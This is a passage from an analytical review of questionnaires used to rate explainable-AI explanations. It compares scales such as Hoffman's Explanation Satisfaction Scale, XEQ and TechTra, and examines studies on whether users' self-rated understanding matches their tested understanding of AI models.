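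Baer and colleagues started with a seven-item version of the scale and removed the items on how to use the system and how accurate it is. The remaining five correlated with one another at .65 to .83, much higher than the average of about .27 in the German study. This gives some reason to suspect that the items on understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness and usefulness are closely related, while those on use, accuracy and trust are only loosely related to them. But the studies also used different explanations, tasks and languages, which could explain the difference equally well. A factor analysis of all eight items, with a few hundred users, would help to settle the question.

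The German study also provided a test of whether the scale could distinguish between explanations. One group received only two accuracy percentages for each AI model. The other also received a visual explanation showing which images the model was uncertain about. The researchers expected the visual explanation to be more satisfying, but the average ratings differed by only 0.11 on the five-point scale (*p* = .248).

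Nobody knew beforehand that the visual explanation was better, so this result does not count as a failed validation. Some participants found the visual explanation's background colours confusing, and the groups may really have been about equally satisfied. Even with nearly 200 participants, the study cannot show whether they were or whether the scale missed a difference. When ratings do not differ, researchers need earlier evidence that the scale can detect differences before they can conclude that the explanations were equally good, and the 2018 study, with its eight volunteers, provides very little such evidence.

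### Is satisfaction separate from other favourable ratings?

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, provide the kind of analysis that the 2018 study lacks, though not with Hoffman's items. They showed 166 people six product reviews that an AI system had classified as genuine or fake, each with a written explanation of the classification and another that highlighted words in the review. Participants compared the two explanations on 13 items, with answers ranging from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. The items were meant to measure understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (mental effort).

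Naveed and colleagues then ran a confirmatory factor analysis. In this method, the researcher assigns each item to an underlying quantity, or factor, and the analysis estimates how strongly the factors correlate once measurement error is removed. The items for each factor agreed well, with alphas from .71 to .88, so the questionnaire would have passed an ordinary reliability check.

The factors were almost impossible to tell apart, however. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at about .99. Under the Fornell–Larcker criterion, a standard check of discriminant validity, a factor should be more closely related to its own items than to any other factor. This sets an upper limit on each factor's correlations with the others. Their correlation was well above the limits for satisfaction (.87) and understandability (.84).

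The .99 correlation between satisfaction and understandability is what we would expect if satisfaction is a feeling of understanding, as Hoffman defines it, but it is weak evidence for that definition. Satisfaction also correlated at .95 with trust and .93 with decision support, and understandability correlated at .97 with trust, which nobody defines as a feeling of understanding. Naveed and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which people form one overall impression and answer most questions in line with it. If so, the .99 shows that people liked one explanation better and rated it higher on both measures.

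Cognitive load was the exception, with correlations of only .21 to .35. People may be able to separate effort from their general impression. But its two items were also the only ones where choosing an explanation meant rating it worse, as in "It was more mentally demanding to understand the explanation". Some participants may have misread these items or answered them without thinking, which would lower the correlations even if effort was part of the same impression. Hoffman's scale has no such item, so a study of it could not reveal this problem.

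The design probably increased the overlap, because people who have to choose between two explanations 13 times in a row can easily pick a favourite and stick to it. The analysis also used 996 evaluations, six from each person, which provide less information than evaluations from 996 people would. The figure of .99 should not be applied to Hoffman's scale, where users rate one explanation at a time and the items are more specific. An item on whether an explanation "has sufficient detail" leaves less room for a general impression than "I am more satisfied with the explanation".

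The overlap also appears outside side-by-side comparisons. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the outcome to be different. They rated explanations in 30 scenarios on satisfaction and on qualities such as feasibility, completeness, trust and fairness. Scenarios with high average ratings on one quality tended to have high ratings on the others. Some of this overlap may be real, since a well-made explanation can be good in several ways, but ratings alone cannot show how much of it is a halo effect.

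Here, too, one item behaved differently from the others. The complexity scale ran from "too simple" to "too complex", with the ideal in the middle, and the most satisfying explanations were mostly rated near the middle. Such an item is useful because people who like an explanation cannot express that by choosing the highest number. Developers can also use it to see what to change, whereas a low rating for detail on Hoffman's scale could come from users who wanted more detail or from users who felt overwhelmed.

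### "Valid" or "not validated"?

Baer and colleagues write that the scale is widely used but "has not been psychometrically validated", so they treated participants' ratings as exploratory and reported each item separately. Taken literally, their statement leaves out the 2018 study, but it describes the evidence much more accurately than Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion that the scale is valid. Even with a lenient count, the vote fell short of the paper's own cut-off in two groups, and the only comparison of good and bad explanations was too small to be conclusive.

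The best argument for the scale, which does not depend on that study, is that asking people whether they feel satisfied is an obvious way to find out. It would take unusual evidence to show that someone who strongly agrees with its items is not satisfied. Hoffman and colleagues make a similar point about face validity, which is whether an item appears to measure what it should. Their example is a question about how smart people think they are compared with the average person, which has face validity as a measure of *self-perceived* intelligence because that is what it asks about.

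By the same reasoning, the item "From the explanation, I understand how the system works" has face validity as a measure of perceived understanding. This is a good reason to use it for that purpose, but a weaker reason to add up all eight items, since the total is only meaningful if they measure the same thing or if the researcher has decided that each deserves equal weight. Just as the question about being smart is a poor substitute for an intelligence test, this item has no face validity as a measure of demonstrated understanding.

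Hoffman and colleagues were more cautious in 2023. *Measures for explainable AI* leaves out the vote, the alpha and the volunteers' ratings, and no longer states that the scale is valid. It describes their research as "small-scale, targeted studies" and says that psychometric research on the validity of XAI scales would be valuable. But it gives no reliability or validity figures for its seven-item version of the scale, and the 2018 results are for a different set of items.

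## Do other questionnaires measure explanation quality better?

Several research groups have developed alternatives to Hoffman's scale, and most of the newer groups tested theirs on dozens or hundreds of people, whereas Hoffman's team used eight volunteers. These alternatives have better evidence of consistent scores, and two have good evidence that scores rise when explanations improve. But none of the groups appears to have checked whether people with higher scores understand the AI better.

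### A usability questionnaire adapted to explanations

Andreas Holzinger and colleagues published the System Causability Scale in 2020. "Causability" is their word for how well an explanation gives its user a causal understanding. They modelled the scale on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that developers have used since 1986 to measure how easy a product is to use. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) point out that both questionnaires were designed more for brevity than for validity.

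Users answer Holzinger's ten items on a five-point scale. One item is about whether the explanations helped the user understand causality, and another is about whether the data included all the relevant known causal factors in enough detail. A doctor might be able to judge the second for a heart-disease model, but a rejected loan applicant can hardly know all the relevant causes of default. Most of the other items are about practical matters that Hoffman's scale leaves out, such as whether the user could change the level of detail, needed help or found inconsistencies between explanations.

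According to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, the only validation of Holzinger's scale was one small pilot study in medicine, and questionnaires derived from an older scale rely on that scale for their validity. This support is weak, because evidence that a questionnaire measures software usability does not show that new items about causes measure causal understanding.

*Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* reports more evidence for the 2025 Italian version, though only about its wording. Fifteen experts voted on the items, much as in Hoffman's study. The item on whether most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly had a content validity ratio of only .08, so the researchers removed it. The question is an odd one for users because they know only their own reactions. When Rossberg and colleagues borrowed from Holzinger's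 scale for their own questionnaire, people in their focus groups also objected to guessing what others would understand.

The item on understanding causality, which is central to the scale, may have failed too. Its reported ratio is .55, just above the cut-off of .49, but 15 voters cannot produce that figure, since eleven "necessary" votes give .47 and twelve give .60. The team reworded the item and kept it, then had five students think aloud while answering the nine-item version. They reported no reliability figures and recommended caution until someone checks whether scores are stable over time.

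### Rating a whole conversation

People often want more than one explanation. A rejected loan applicant may ask why the bank said no, then what would help next time, then how the bank calculated a score it mentioned. Users rate the whole exchange on the XAI Experience Quality (XEQ) scale. Its 18 items cover four dimensions: learning (whether the experience develops knowledge or competence), utility (whether it helps with the task), fulfilment (whether it achieves the purpose of the explanations) and engagement (the quality of the interaction).

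XEQ's developers started with 33 items from Hoffman's and Holzinger's questionnaires and wrote seven more on interaction. They merged overlapping items, asked 13 XAI experts how relevant the rest were and kept 18. For the pilot study, 238 people viewed a student's conversation with a chatbot that recommends courses, or a welfare applicant's session on a website that processes claims, and answered the items as if they were that user. About half saw a deliberately worse version, with explanations that were less varied and less suited to the user's questions and knowledge.

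Cronbach's alpha was .956, partly because the questionnaire is long. If the items have equal variances, this alpha implies an average correlation between items of about .55, and eight items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of .91. When 35 of the students answered again four weeks later, their two sets of scores correlated at .76. Hoffman and colleagues report no retest.

The better versions averaged 71 points out of 90 and the worse ones 58, or 3.9 and 3.2 per item. The paper reports the size of this difference as *d* = 1.76, but the *p*-value of its t-test implies only about .8. The lower figure fits better with another result in the paper. A statistical classifier that used all 18 answers correctly identified which version a person had seen only 63% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. A simple cut-off on the total score should be right about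 81% of the time if *d* is 1.76, and about 66% if it is .8. Even .8 is a large effect, and this comparison included far more people than Hoffman's.

The evidence for four separate dimensions is weaker. An exploratory factor analysis found one dominant factor, which the developers call overall experience quality. They had assigned the items to the four dimensions by their own judgment, and they report that every item was strongly related to its dimension. But if one factor underlies all 18 items, almost any division into four groups would produce that result. The developers do not report whether four factors fit the answers better than one. Until someone shows that they do, a low "utility" score may only mean that users disliked the experience in general.

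XEQ is also a poor choice for researchers who mainly want to measure perceived understanding. Of its 18 items, "The experience has improved my understanding of how the AI system works" had the lowest correlation with the total score (.62). As with Hoffman's scale, the total can therefore rise even when users don't feel they understand the system any better.

Another item gives designers a reason to make the AI look better than it is. The original pool included a version of Hoffman's item on whether users learned how accurate the system is, but the final scale has an item on whether the information showed that the system "performs well". An explanation that correctly showed that a model was poor should therefore score badly on this item.

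### A check against the explanation itself

Giulia Vilone and Luca Longo's twelve-item questionnaire, also for users, came closer to being tested against an outside standard. In *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations* (2023), they ran a pilot study, revised the questions and examined the new version with a factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha. They then compared people's answers with quantitative metrics and concluded that the questionnaire was valid and reliable.

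Researchers can calculate metrics of this kind without asking users, for example by counting how many of an explanation's rules are correct. If ratings rise and fall with such a metric, users are probably responding to something real about the explanations and not only to their appearance. There is no comparable evidence for Hoffman's scale. But these metrics don't measure whether people understand an explanation, and a person can misread a correct one, as some people did with the feature attribution of Alex's credit-card score.

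### Rating the technology instead of the explanation

A system can be easy to follow without explaining itself in words, for instance because a light shows what it is doing. In *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026) therefore ask users about the technology as a whole. Their perception scale has ten items that begin "It seems transparent to me" and end with phrases such as how the product works, what personal data it uses or what it will do next. A parallel scale, with items that begin "It should be transparent to me", measures how much users want to know. Answers range from 1 to 7.

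The second scale, which measures how much transparency people want, improves on Hoffman's because a low rating for an explanation is less of a problem if nobody wanted the information. In the first study, 191 people rated their washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot. They found the chatbot the least transparent and wanted transparency from it the most. Across all three studies, perceived and wanted transparency were almost unrelated, so neither rating can substitute for the other.

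In the second study, 23 user-experience professionals tried out the scales. The third study tested the scales with a humanoid robot called Pepper, which guessed each participant's age and identified a flower. Pepper also explained its answers to 34 of the 73 participants, who rated it 4.69 on average, compared with 3.96 in the group without explanations. The perception scale can therefore detect a fairly small change in design, although participants' attitude towards robots accounted for more of the variation in ratings (15%) than the explanation did (8%). The scale's alpha was .91.

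But Pepper's explanations were fictional. A person in the next room was controlling the robot, and its estimate was the age the participant had given earlier plus one year. One participant wrote that Pepper had "precisely explained" how it guessed. The scale did what it was designed to do, but people can rate a system as transparent while misunderstanding how it works. Hein and colleagues say that their scales do not measure whether users have an accurate picture of a technology, and they recommend knowledge questions for that. They asked participants what reasons they assumed for Pepper's answers, but they don't report comparing the replies with the ratings.

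The Subjective Information Processing Awareness Scale also rates a system, but more narrowly. Two of its six items are about whether users know what information the system collects, two about whether they understand what it does with that information, and two about whether they can predict its results. The last two are close to a self-rated version of forward simulation, so it would be natural to pair them with a test of users' actual predictions. Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, gave the scale to 317 users of Germany's Covid contact-tracing app and 230 Spotify users, and found alphas of .93 and .91. They suggest comparing scores with performance but did not do so.

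Schrills and colleagues did find that wording matters a great deal. The Spotify users also answered a plain-language version of the same six items, and the two versions correlated at only .52. They suspect that items beginning with "I", which are more common in the plain version, lead people to answer partly from their general view of themselves. Consistent with this, scores on the plain version were more closely related to how much people like engaging with technology (.33, compared with .14 for the original). Hoffman's item on understanding how the system works also uses "I", so ratings on it may partly reflect general confidence with technology rather than the explanation.

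### Rating the inputs

The Feature Understandability Scale is used before any explanation exists. People rate how understandable an input feature is, such as a credit score or the stage of a tumour, so that designers can build models from features their users understand. Rossberg and colleagues recruited 1,440 people, each of whom rated three of nine features, and produced an eight-item scale for numerical features and a nine-item scale for categorical ones.

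Their statistical work is the most thorough of the group. They identified two factors in half of the data, confirmed them in the other half and showed that a single factor fitted much worse, a comparison missing for XEQ. The first factor covers knowing what a feature represents and how it is measured. The second consists of three items on whether the feature is important, should be used for the prediction and has a fair influence. These items are about approval more than understanding. A mortgage applicant may know exactly what a postcode is and still object to its use. Designers who want to know whether people understand a feature should therefore look at the first factor alone.

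Rossberg and colleagues define understanding as grasping something well enough to explain it to another person. That would make a good test, but they did not ask participants to explain any of the features.

### The questionnaires side by side

| Questionnaire | What is rated | Who rates | Items | Sample | Compared with a test of understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale (2018) | Feeling of understanding after an explanation | Users | 8 | 35 experts, 8 volunteers | No |
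| System Causability Scale (2020) | Explanations and their delivery | Users | 10 | One small medical pilot | No comparison known |
| Italian version (2025) | The same | Users | 9 | 15 experts, 5 students | No |
| XEQ | A whole series of explanations | Users | 18 | 13 experts, 238 people | No |
| Vilone and Longo (2023) | Explanations | Users | 12 | Pilot study, then a revised version | No comparison known; compared with calculated metrics |
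| TechTra (2026) | Transparency of a technology | Users | 10, plus 10 on need | 191, 23 and 73 people | No |
| Subjective Information Processing Awareness Scale (2024) | Awareness of how a system processes information | Users | 6 | 317 and 230 people | No |
| Feature Understandability Scale (2025) | Input features | Intended audience | 8 or 9 | 1,440 people | No |

The omission in the last column is understandable, because researchers can reuse a questionnaire almost unchanged for a loan model and a robot, but someone has to write a new test for each system. Still, the developers had systems and participants at hand and could have added a few prediction questions. Without them, researchers can choose among these scales by what they want rated, but have no reason to think that one tracks demonstrated understanding better than another.

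### What satisfied people are satisfied with

Researchers can also ask a single question about satisfaction and find which other ratings predict it, instead of developing a better satisfaction scale. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* does this with 196 people's ratings of 30 explanations. One explanation told a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education, who worked 20 hours a week, that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary.

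The researchers used a regression to estimate how much satisfaction changes when one quality goes up by a point and the others stay the same. Satisfaction and most of the qualities had six-point scales.

| Quality | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Trust (the change would bring about the outcome) | +0.36 |
| Feasibility (the change is realistic) | +0.36 |
| Completeness | +0.17 |
| Complexity (from too simple to too complex) | +0.08 |
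| Consistency | +0.07 |
| Fairness | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Understandability | −0.07 |

Together, the seven qualities accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without trust and feasibility, the other five accounted for 58%. A model fitted to 24 of the explanations predicted satisfaction with the other six almost as well as it predicted new ratings of those 24, so the pattern does not depend on a few unusual cases.

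The understandability item asked only whether participants had understood the phrasing, mainly to identify those with poor English, and most people gave it high ratings. It also overlaps with the other qualities, which makes its separate contribution hard to interpret. Its negative figure therefore does not mean that people dislike understandable explanations.

The two strongest predictors matter more here because neither requires understanding the AI. People can judge whether a degree is a realistic goal, and whether it would lead to a better salary, from what they know about education and jobs. If the model had given little weight to education, they could not have noticed. The results are correlational, and the ratings probably include a halo effect, so raising feasibility might not raise satisfaction by the full 0.36. But the results suggest that people are satisfied with this kind of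 explanation largely when it sounds like good advice.

### A new questionnaire for almost every study

Few researchers measure explanation quality with an instrument that others also use. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that evaluated explanations with users and found 30 different qualities that researchers had tried to measure. Only 19 of the studies (26%) used an evaluation framework, such as a questionnaire or scale, that another study in the sample also used, and most research teams had made up their own. The review left out studies of image heatmaps and of robots or chatbots that explain their own actions, where researchers' habits may differ.

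Hein and colleagues note that researchers commonly write a single item on transparency for their own study, which saves time but leaves readers with no evidence about what the item measures. Kim and colleagues found that even studies using the same framework applied it in different ways, as has happened with Hoffman's scale.

XEQ's developers hope to give researchers a common reference point by collecting ratings of more than 100 real systems. They plan to then place each new system in a band, from "bad" for the lowest quarter to "excellent" for the top tenth. System builders could then find out whether an average of 3.5 is good, which they cannot learn from Hoffman's scale, but only if enough research teams use the same 18 items.

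## Do people who say they understand score higher on tests?

Unlike the questionnaires' developers, researchers who study particular explanations often test people's understanding as well. They can then check whether users who give higher ratings also score higher, which is relative accuracy, or whether the explanation with the higher average rating also produces the higher average score. The two checks can give different results. If a new layout raised every user's rating by one point and every user's score by two questions, the better layout would have the higher average rating, but individual ratings could still be useless for finding the users who had understood.

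### An experiment with misplaced heatmaps

Baer and colleagues compared individual users in the most detail, in an experiment with curves and heatmaps. One group received fully correct heatmaps. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it fell on the peak or valley that determined the AI's decision, and the rest fell on a neighbouring stretch that did not affect the decision. The heatmaps had the same colours and smoothness in every group, so users could not tell from a heatmap's appearance how correct it was.

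The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision for 20 new curves without feedback. Each curve had two possible answers, so guessing would give an accuracy of about .50.

| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Correlation between ratings and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | .28 to .43 |
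| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | Mostly near zero |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | Mostly near zero |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | Mostly near zero |

Participants with 70% or 55% correct heatmaps did clearly worse than those with fully correct ones. The result for 85% is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval runs from 15 percentage points worse to 2 points better. The fully correct group was split between people who predicted well and people who did little better than guess, which its average doesn't show. In the two lowest groups, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 test cases right.

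After the test, participants rated five statements adapted from Hoffman's Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI worked was 59% with fully correct heatmaps, 40% with 70% correct heatmaps and 37% with 55% correct ones. Between the best and worst heatmaps, agreement fell by just over a third, while participants' advantage over guessing on the test fell proportionally much more, from 19 percentage points to 2.5. Every group received a heatmap, so the experiment can't show how many people would have agreed without one, or with a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but adds no information.

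The link was weak for individuals too. Averaged across the four groups, the correlation between each of the five ratings and accuracy was no higher than .24, far below the ratings' correlations of .65 or more with one another.

### What a correlation of .24 is worth

The best of the five ratings had a correlation of .24 with accuracy. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, so this rating accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy (.24² = .058). Baer and colleagues used rank correlations, so strictly the 6% refers to variation in people's rank order.

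A trainer who had to guess which of two users is the better predictor would be right half the time by chance. With a correlation of .24, picking the user with the higher self-rating would be right about 58% of the time, assuming roughly normal distributions and no ties. Even the highest correlation in the study, .43 with fully correct heatmaps, would only raise this to about 65%. A trainer who relied on the ratings would therefore send many of the wrong people for extra training.

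### Could noisy measures hide a stronger link?

A correlation between two measures can be weak because the things they measure are weakly related, or because one or both of the measures are noisy. Someone who understands the AI well may misclick or give a cautious rating, and someone who understands nothing may guess luckily. Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation, which dates from 1904, estimates what the correlation would be without such noise:

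$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

Here *r<sub>xx</sub>* and *r<sub>yy</sub>* are the reliabilities of the two measures. If the ratings have a reliability of .86, the alpha that Hoffman's team reported in 2018, and the test has a reliability of .50, then

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{.24}{\sqrt{.86 \times .50}} \approx .37$$

A correlation of .37 accounts for about 13% of the variation, roughly twice as much as before but still not much. The reliability of .86 is probably too high for a single rating because it comes from a whole scale, and a lower figure would raise the corrected correlation slightly. But noise cannot plausibly account for most of the gap. For a true correlation of .80 to appear as .24, both reliabilities would have to be about .30, and ratings that noisy would be unlikely to correlate with one another at .65 or more.

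The correction also helps only with the theoretical question of how closely the feeling of understanding is related to the ability to predict. Ordinary ratings still contain the noise, so .24 is still the relevant figure for judging users from them.

The .50 for the test is an assumption, but the published figures allow a check. The Kuder–Richardson formula 21 estimates the reliability of a test with right-or-wrong questions from nothing more than the mean and the spread of its scores:

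$$r_{yy} \approx \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{M(k-M)}{k s^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of questions, *M* is the average number of correct answers and *s*² is the variance of that number across people. For the four groups in the experiment, the formula gives reliabilities of about .85, .67, .29 and .21, from the most correct heatmaps to the least. The average reliability is .50, but the test was far more reliable in some groups than in others.

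The reason is that near-chance scores contain little real variation for ratings to correlate with. If everyone in a group had guessed on all 20 questions, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about .112. The two lowest groups had standard deviations of .131 and .125, so most of the differences between participants in those groups were probably luck, which ratings of understanding can't predict. Statisticians call the general problem restriction of range. Two measures that are strongly related across a wide range of people can be barely related among people who are much alike on one of them.

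Baer and colleagues conclude that ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. But if the underlying link was equally strong in every group and only the reliability of the test changed, the correlations of .28 to .43 would still shrink to between .14 and .25 in the two lowest groups. With about 50 people, a true correlation of zero will often come out anywhere between −.28 and +.28, so correlations that small could hardly be distinguished from zero. The near-zero correlations with 70% and 55% correct heatmaps are therefore weak evidence that the ratings had become less informative.

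The result for the group with 85% correct heatmaps is harder to explain. This group still included people who predicted well, and the same calculation gives expected correlations of .25 to .38, but Baer and colleagues found almost no correlation for most items. A slightly misplaced heatmap may look as convincing as a correct one, so that people who could use it and people who couldn't rated their understanding about the same. But a sample of 51 is small, and researchers should replicate this result first.

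Baer and colleagues also split the fully correct group by accuracy. Ratings correlated with accuracy at .21 to .33 among the 23 people who got at least 16 cases right, and at −.15 to .10 among the other 28. They rightly advise caution about this split. The results don't establish that only people who understand can judge how well they understand, because splitting people by their scores restricts the range in both halves, and with 23 people even a correlation of .33 is compatible with a true value of zero.

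### Is the test at fault?

A person's rating can also be right when their test score is misleading. As described earlier, only 12 of the 23 people who predicted accurately with fully correct heatmaps could name the pattern the AI used. The other 11 might reasonably have rated their understanding of the AI as low, which would have weakened the correlation between ratings and scores even though their ratings were right.

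Conversely, in the group with 85% correct heatmaps, nine of the 17 people who named the right pattern got fewer than 16 cases right. Some may have known what to look for but made mistakes because the heatmap pointed slightly to one side of it, or because random wiggles in the curve hid the peak or valley. Others may have mentioned "peaks" in passing without having worked out the rule.

Naming the pattern doesn't match the ratings any better, at least in the group totals, which suggests that forward simulation isn't the whole problem. With 55% correct heatmaps, about 18 of 48 people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and two named the pattern. With 70% correct heatmaps, 20 agreed and four named it. With fully correct ones, about 30 of 51 agreed and 14 named it. People can know more than they manage to write down, but that would explain the gap only if it were true of most of those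 who agreed.

Some participants may have been rating a different kind of understanding. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap, writing for instance that the AI focused on the hot areas. They understood what a heatmap is for, and that may have been enough to make them feel they understood the AI.

### Confidence in a single answer

A rating at the end of a session covers everything the user has seen. People might judge their understanding more accurately if they rated one answer at a time. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants used explanations of AI agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to work out which goal an agent was pursuing, and stated how confident they were in each answer.

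Accuracy rose with every step up in confidence for one type of explanation, abbreviated DSE, but fell with every step for another, OAD. Participants nevertheless gave the two types similar overall ratings for how understandable they were and how easy they made it to identify the goal. A researcher who had only the overall ratings could not have known whether higher confidence meant higher or lower accuracy.

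Five years earlier, Hase and Bansal (2020) looked for such a link between individual ratings and answers in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, the students saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the model's output for a changed version of the input. They also rated from 1 to 7 whether the explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did".

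Higher ratings were not clearly associated with correct predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For a table of people's personal details that the model used to predict their income, the change was between −2.6 and +5.3 points.

The data do not show that ratings and understanding are unrelated, as Hase and Bansal say themselves, though other researchers often cite this result as evidence that they are. If each step on the rating scale really added five points to the test score, people who gave the highest rating would score about 30 points more than people who gave the lowest, and ratings would be quite useful.

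### Ratings go up, scores go down

The second kind of comparison is between explanations. Rong and colleagues' review lists studies that compared having an explanation with having none. Eight studies found that explanations improved perceived understanding, and three found no clear improvement. For demonstrated understanding, eight studies found an improvement and seven found no effect, a mixed one or a negative one. Four studies are in both of these last two groups because their results depended on the explanation or the task. This count is crude, since a small study can easily miss a real effect, but it suggests that making people feel they understand is easier than helping them predict what a model will do.

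Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, found a case in which ratings and scores moved in opposite directions. They recreated a dashboard that a software company advertises for ranking job applicants. The dashboard was confusing even without an explanation, because the top applicant had an A grade but a much lower "skill match" than some applicants ranked below. In an online experiment, 410 HR managers in Germany first evaluated this plain version, then a second version that added either a list of important features, a "what if?" panel showing what would change the result, or the general criteria behind the ranking.

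The managers rated each version on five items covering trustworthiness, transparency, comprehensibility, usefulness and whether they could act on the information. They also judged five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills", by answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". Random guessing would give about 1.7 correct answers out of five on average.

All three additions raised the average rating by between 0.2 and 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but the test scores followed a different pattern. Kalff and Simbeck divided the managers into three groups by how much they said they knew about AI, and the table shows each group's average number of correct answers before and after the addition.

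| Addition | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → **3.35** |
| "What if?" panel | 2.93 → **2.36** | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → **2.17** | 2.68 → **2.20** | 2.48 → **2.04** |

Bold figures mark statistically significant changes. Ratings and scores diverged most clearly with the ranking criteria. Scores fell by about half a question in every group, while the average rating rose from 2.85 to 3.11. A company that chose its dashboard based on HR managers' opinions would have added the criteria, even though users knew less with them.

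Kalff and Simbeck think the detail overwhelmed people. That would explain the lower scores, but people who feel overwhelmed don't usually give higher ratings. It seems at least as likely that the criteria made managers think they could answer questions the dashboard didn't settle, so they stopped choosing "you can't tell" when it was the right answer. Publishing the answers to each statement would show whether this happened.

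Some of the decline may reflect tiredness, because everyone saw the plain version first and no group saw it twice. Tiredness alone would not explain why the result depended so much on which addition people received. Kalff and Simbeck point out that the managers in the cell with the one large improvement, from 1.98 to 3.35, had by chance started with an unusually low score. They would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but their final average was still the highest in the experiment.

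Managers rated their own AI literacy on items such as "I can explain how AI applications make decisions". On the plain dashboard, those who rated their literacy as high scored lower than those who rated it as low, by between a quarter and almost three quarters of a question. This was true whichever addition to the dashboard they were about to see. Managers who said they knew more about AI in general were therefore not better at reading this dashboard.

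### Better scores without better ratings

Scores can also rise when ratings don't. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of explaining a university admissions algorithm to 199 people recruited online. "White-box" interfaces had a bar chart showing how an applicant's weighted attributes added up to a decision, while "black-box" interfaces showed only the attributes and the decision. Interactive interfaces let people change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision change, while static ones only let them browse applicants. A control group received only a list of the attributes.

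Participants answered 12 questions about the algorithm and rated the statement "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 to 7. Three of the questions were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that nobody could answer them from common sense about what universities want.

Interactive interfaces raised test scores by about two correct answers and people's ratings of their own understanding by about half a point. White-box interfaces added about one correct answer but did not significantly change the ratings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the bar chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was, so they underestimated how well they understood it.

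This explanation is plausible, but the result may not need one. Interactivity raised ratings by about a quarter of a point for every extra correct answer. At that rate, the white-box interfaces would have raised ratings by 0.27 points. The estimated increase was 0.18, with a standard error of 0.23. Ratings may therefore have risen with scores at the same rate as for interactivity, but by too little for a study of this size to detect. The four interfaces also rank in the same order on ratings and test scores when compared with the control group, although the white-box and black-box versions differed by no more than 0.05 points in the ratings.

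The data on participants' backgrounds are more convincing evidence of a gap between ratings and test scores. People who reported greater technical literacy rated their understanding considerably higher but did not score significantly better. People with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly but did not rate their understanding higher. A company that compared ratings from its technical and other staff could easily mistake familiarity with computers for understanding of the algorithm.

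Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) used Hoffman's Satisfaction Scale in *Features of Explainability*. Their 127 participants predicted whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group received counterfactual explanations (e.g. John would have been under the limit if he had had three drinks instead of four), another received causal explanations (e.g. John was over the limit because he had four drinks), and a third was told only that John was over the limit.

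| Explanation | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 27.8 | .636 |
| Causal | 22.8 | .614 |
| Outcome only | 25.9 | .590 |

People were much more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, but they were only slightly more accurate, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues describe this as a dissociation between subjective and objective measures. But the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −1 to +6 percentage points, so counterfactual explanations may well have improved accuracy a little more.

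The outcome-only group received no explanation but still gave an average satisfaction rating of 25.9, or 3.2 per item. They were at least as satisfied as the people who received causal explanations. Someone who is told that John was over the limit "because he drank 4 units" may notice that this isn't much of an explanation, while someone who is told only the outcome has no explanation to criticise. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a middling satisfaction score means an explanation conveyed anything.

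### Where ratings and tests agree

Agreement between ratings and test scores is easier to find when the scores differ a lot. Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods. On the income data, the clearest benefit came from LIME, a form of feature attribution that approximates the model with a simple formula around a single case. LIME raised students' accuracy by 11 percentage points and received the highest average rating, 5.4 out of 7. But students rated a combination of four methods almost as highly, at 5.1, and it changed their accuracy by only 0.3 points, give or take 10. The ratings identified the best method, but a developer could not have told from them that the runner-up might be useless.

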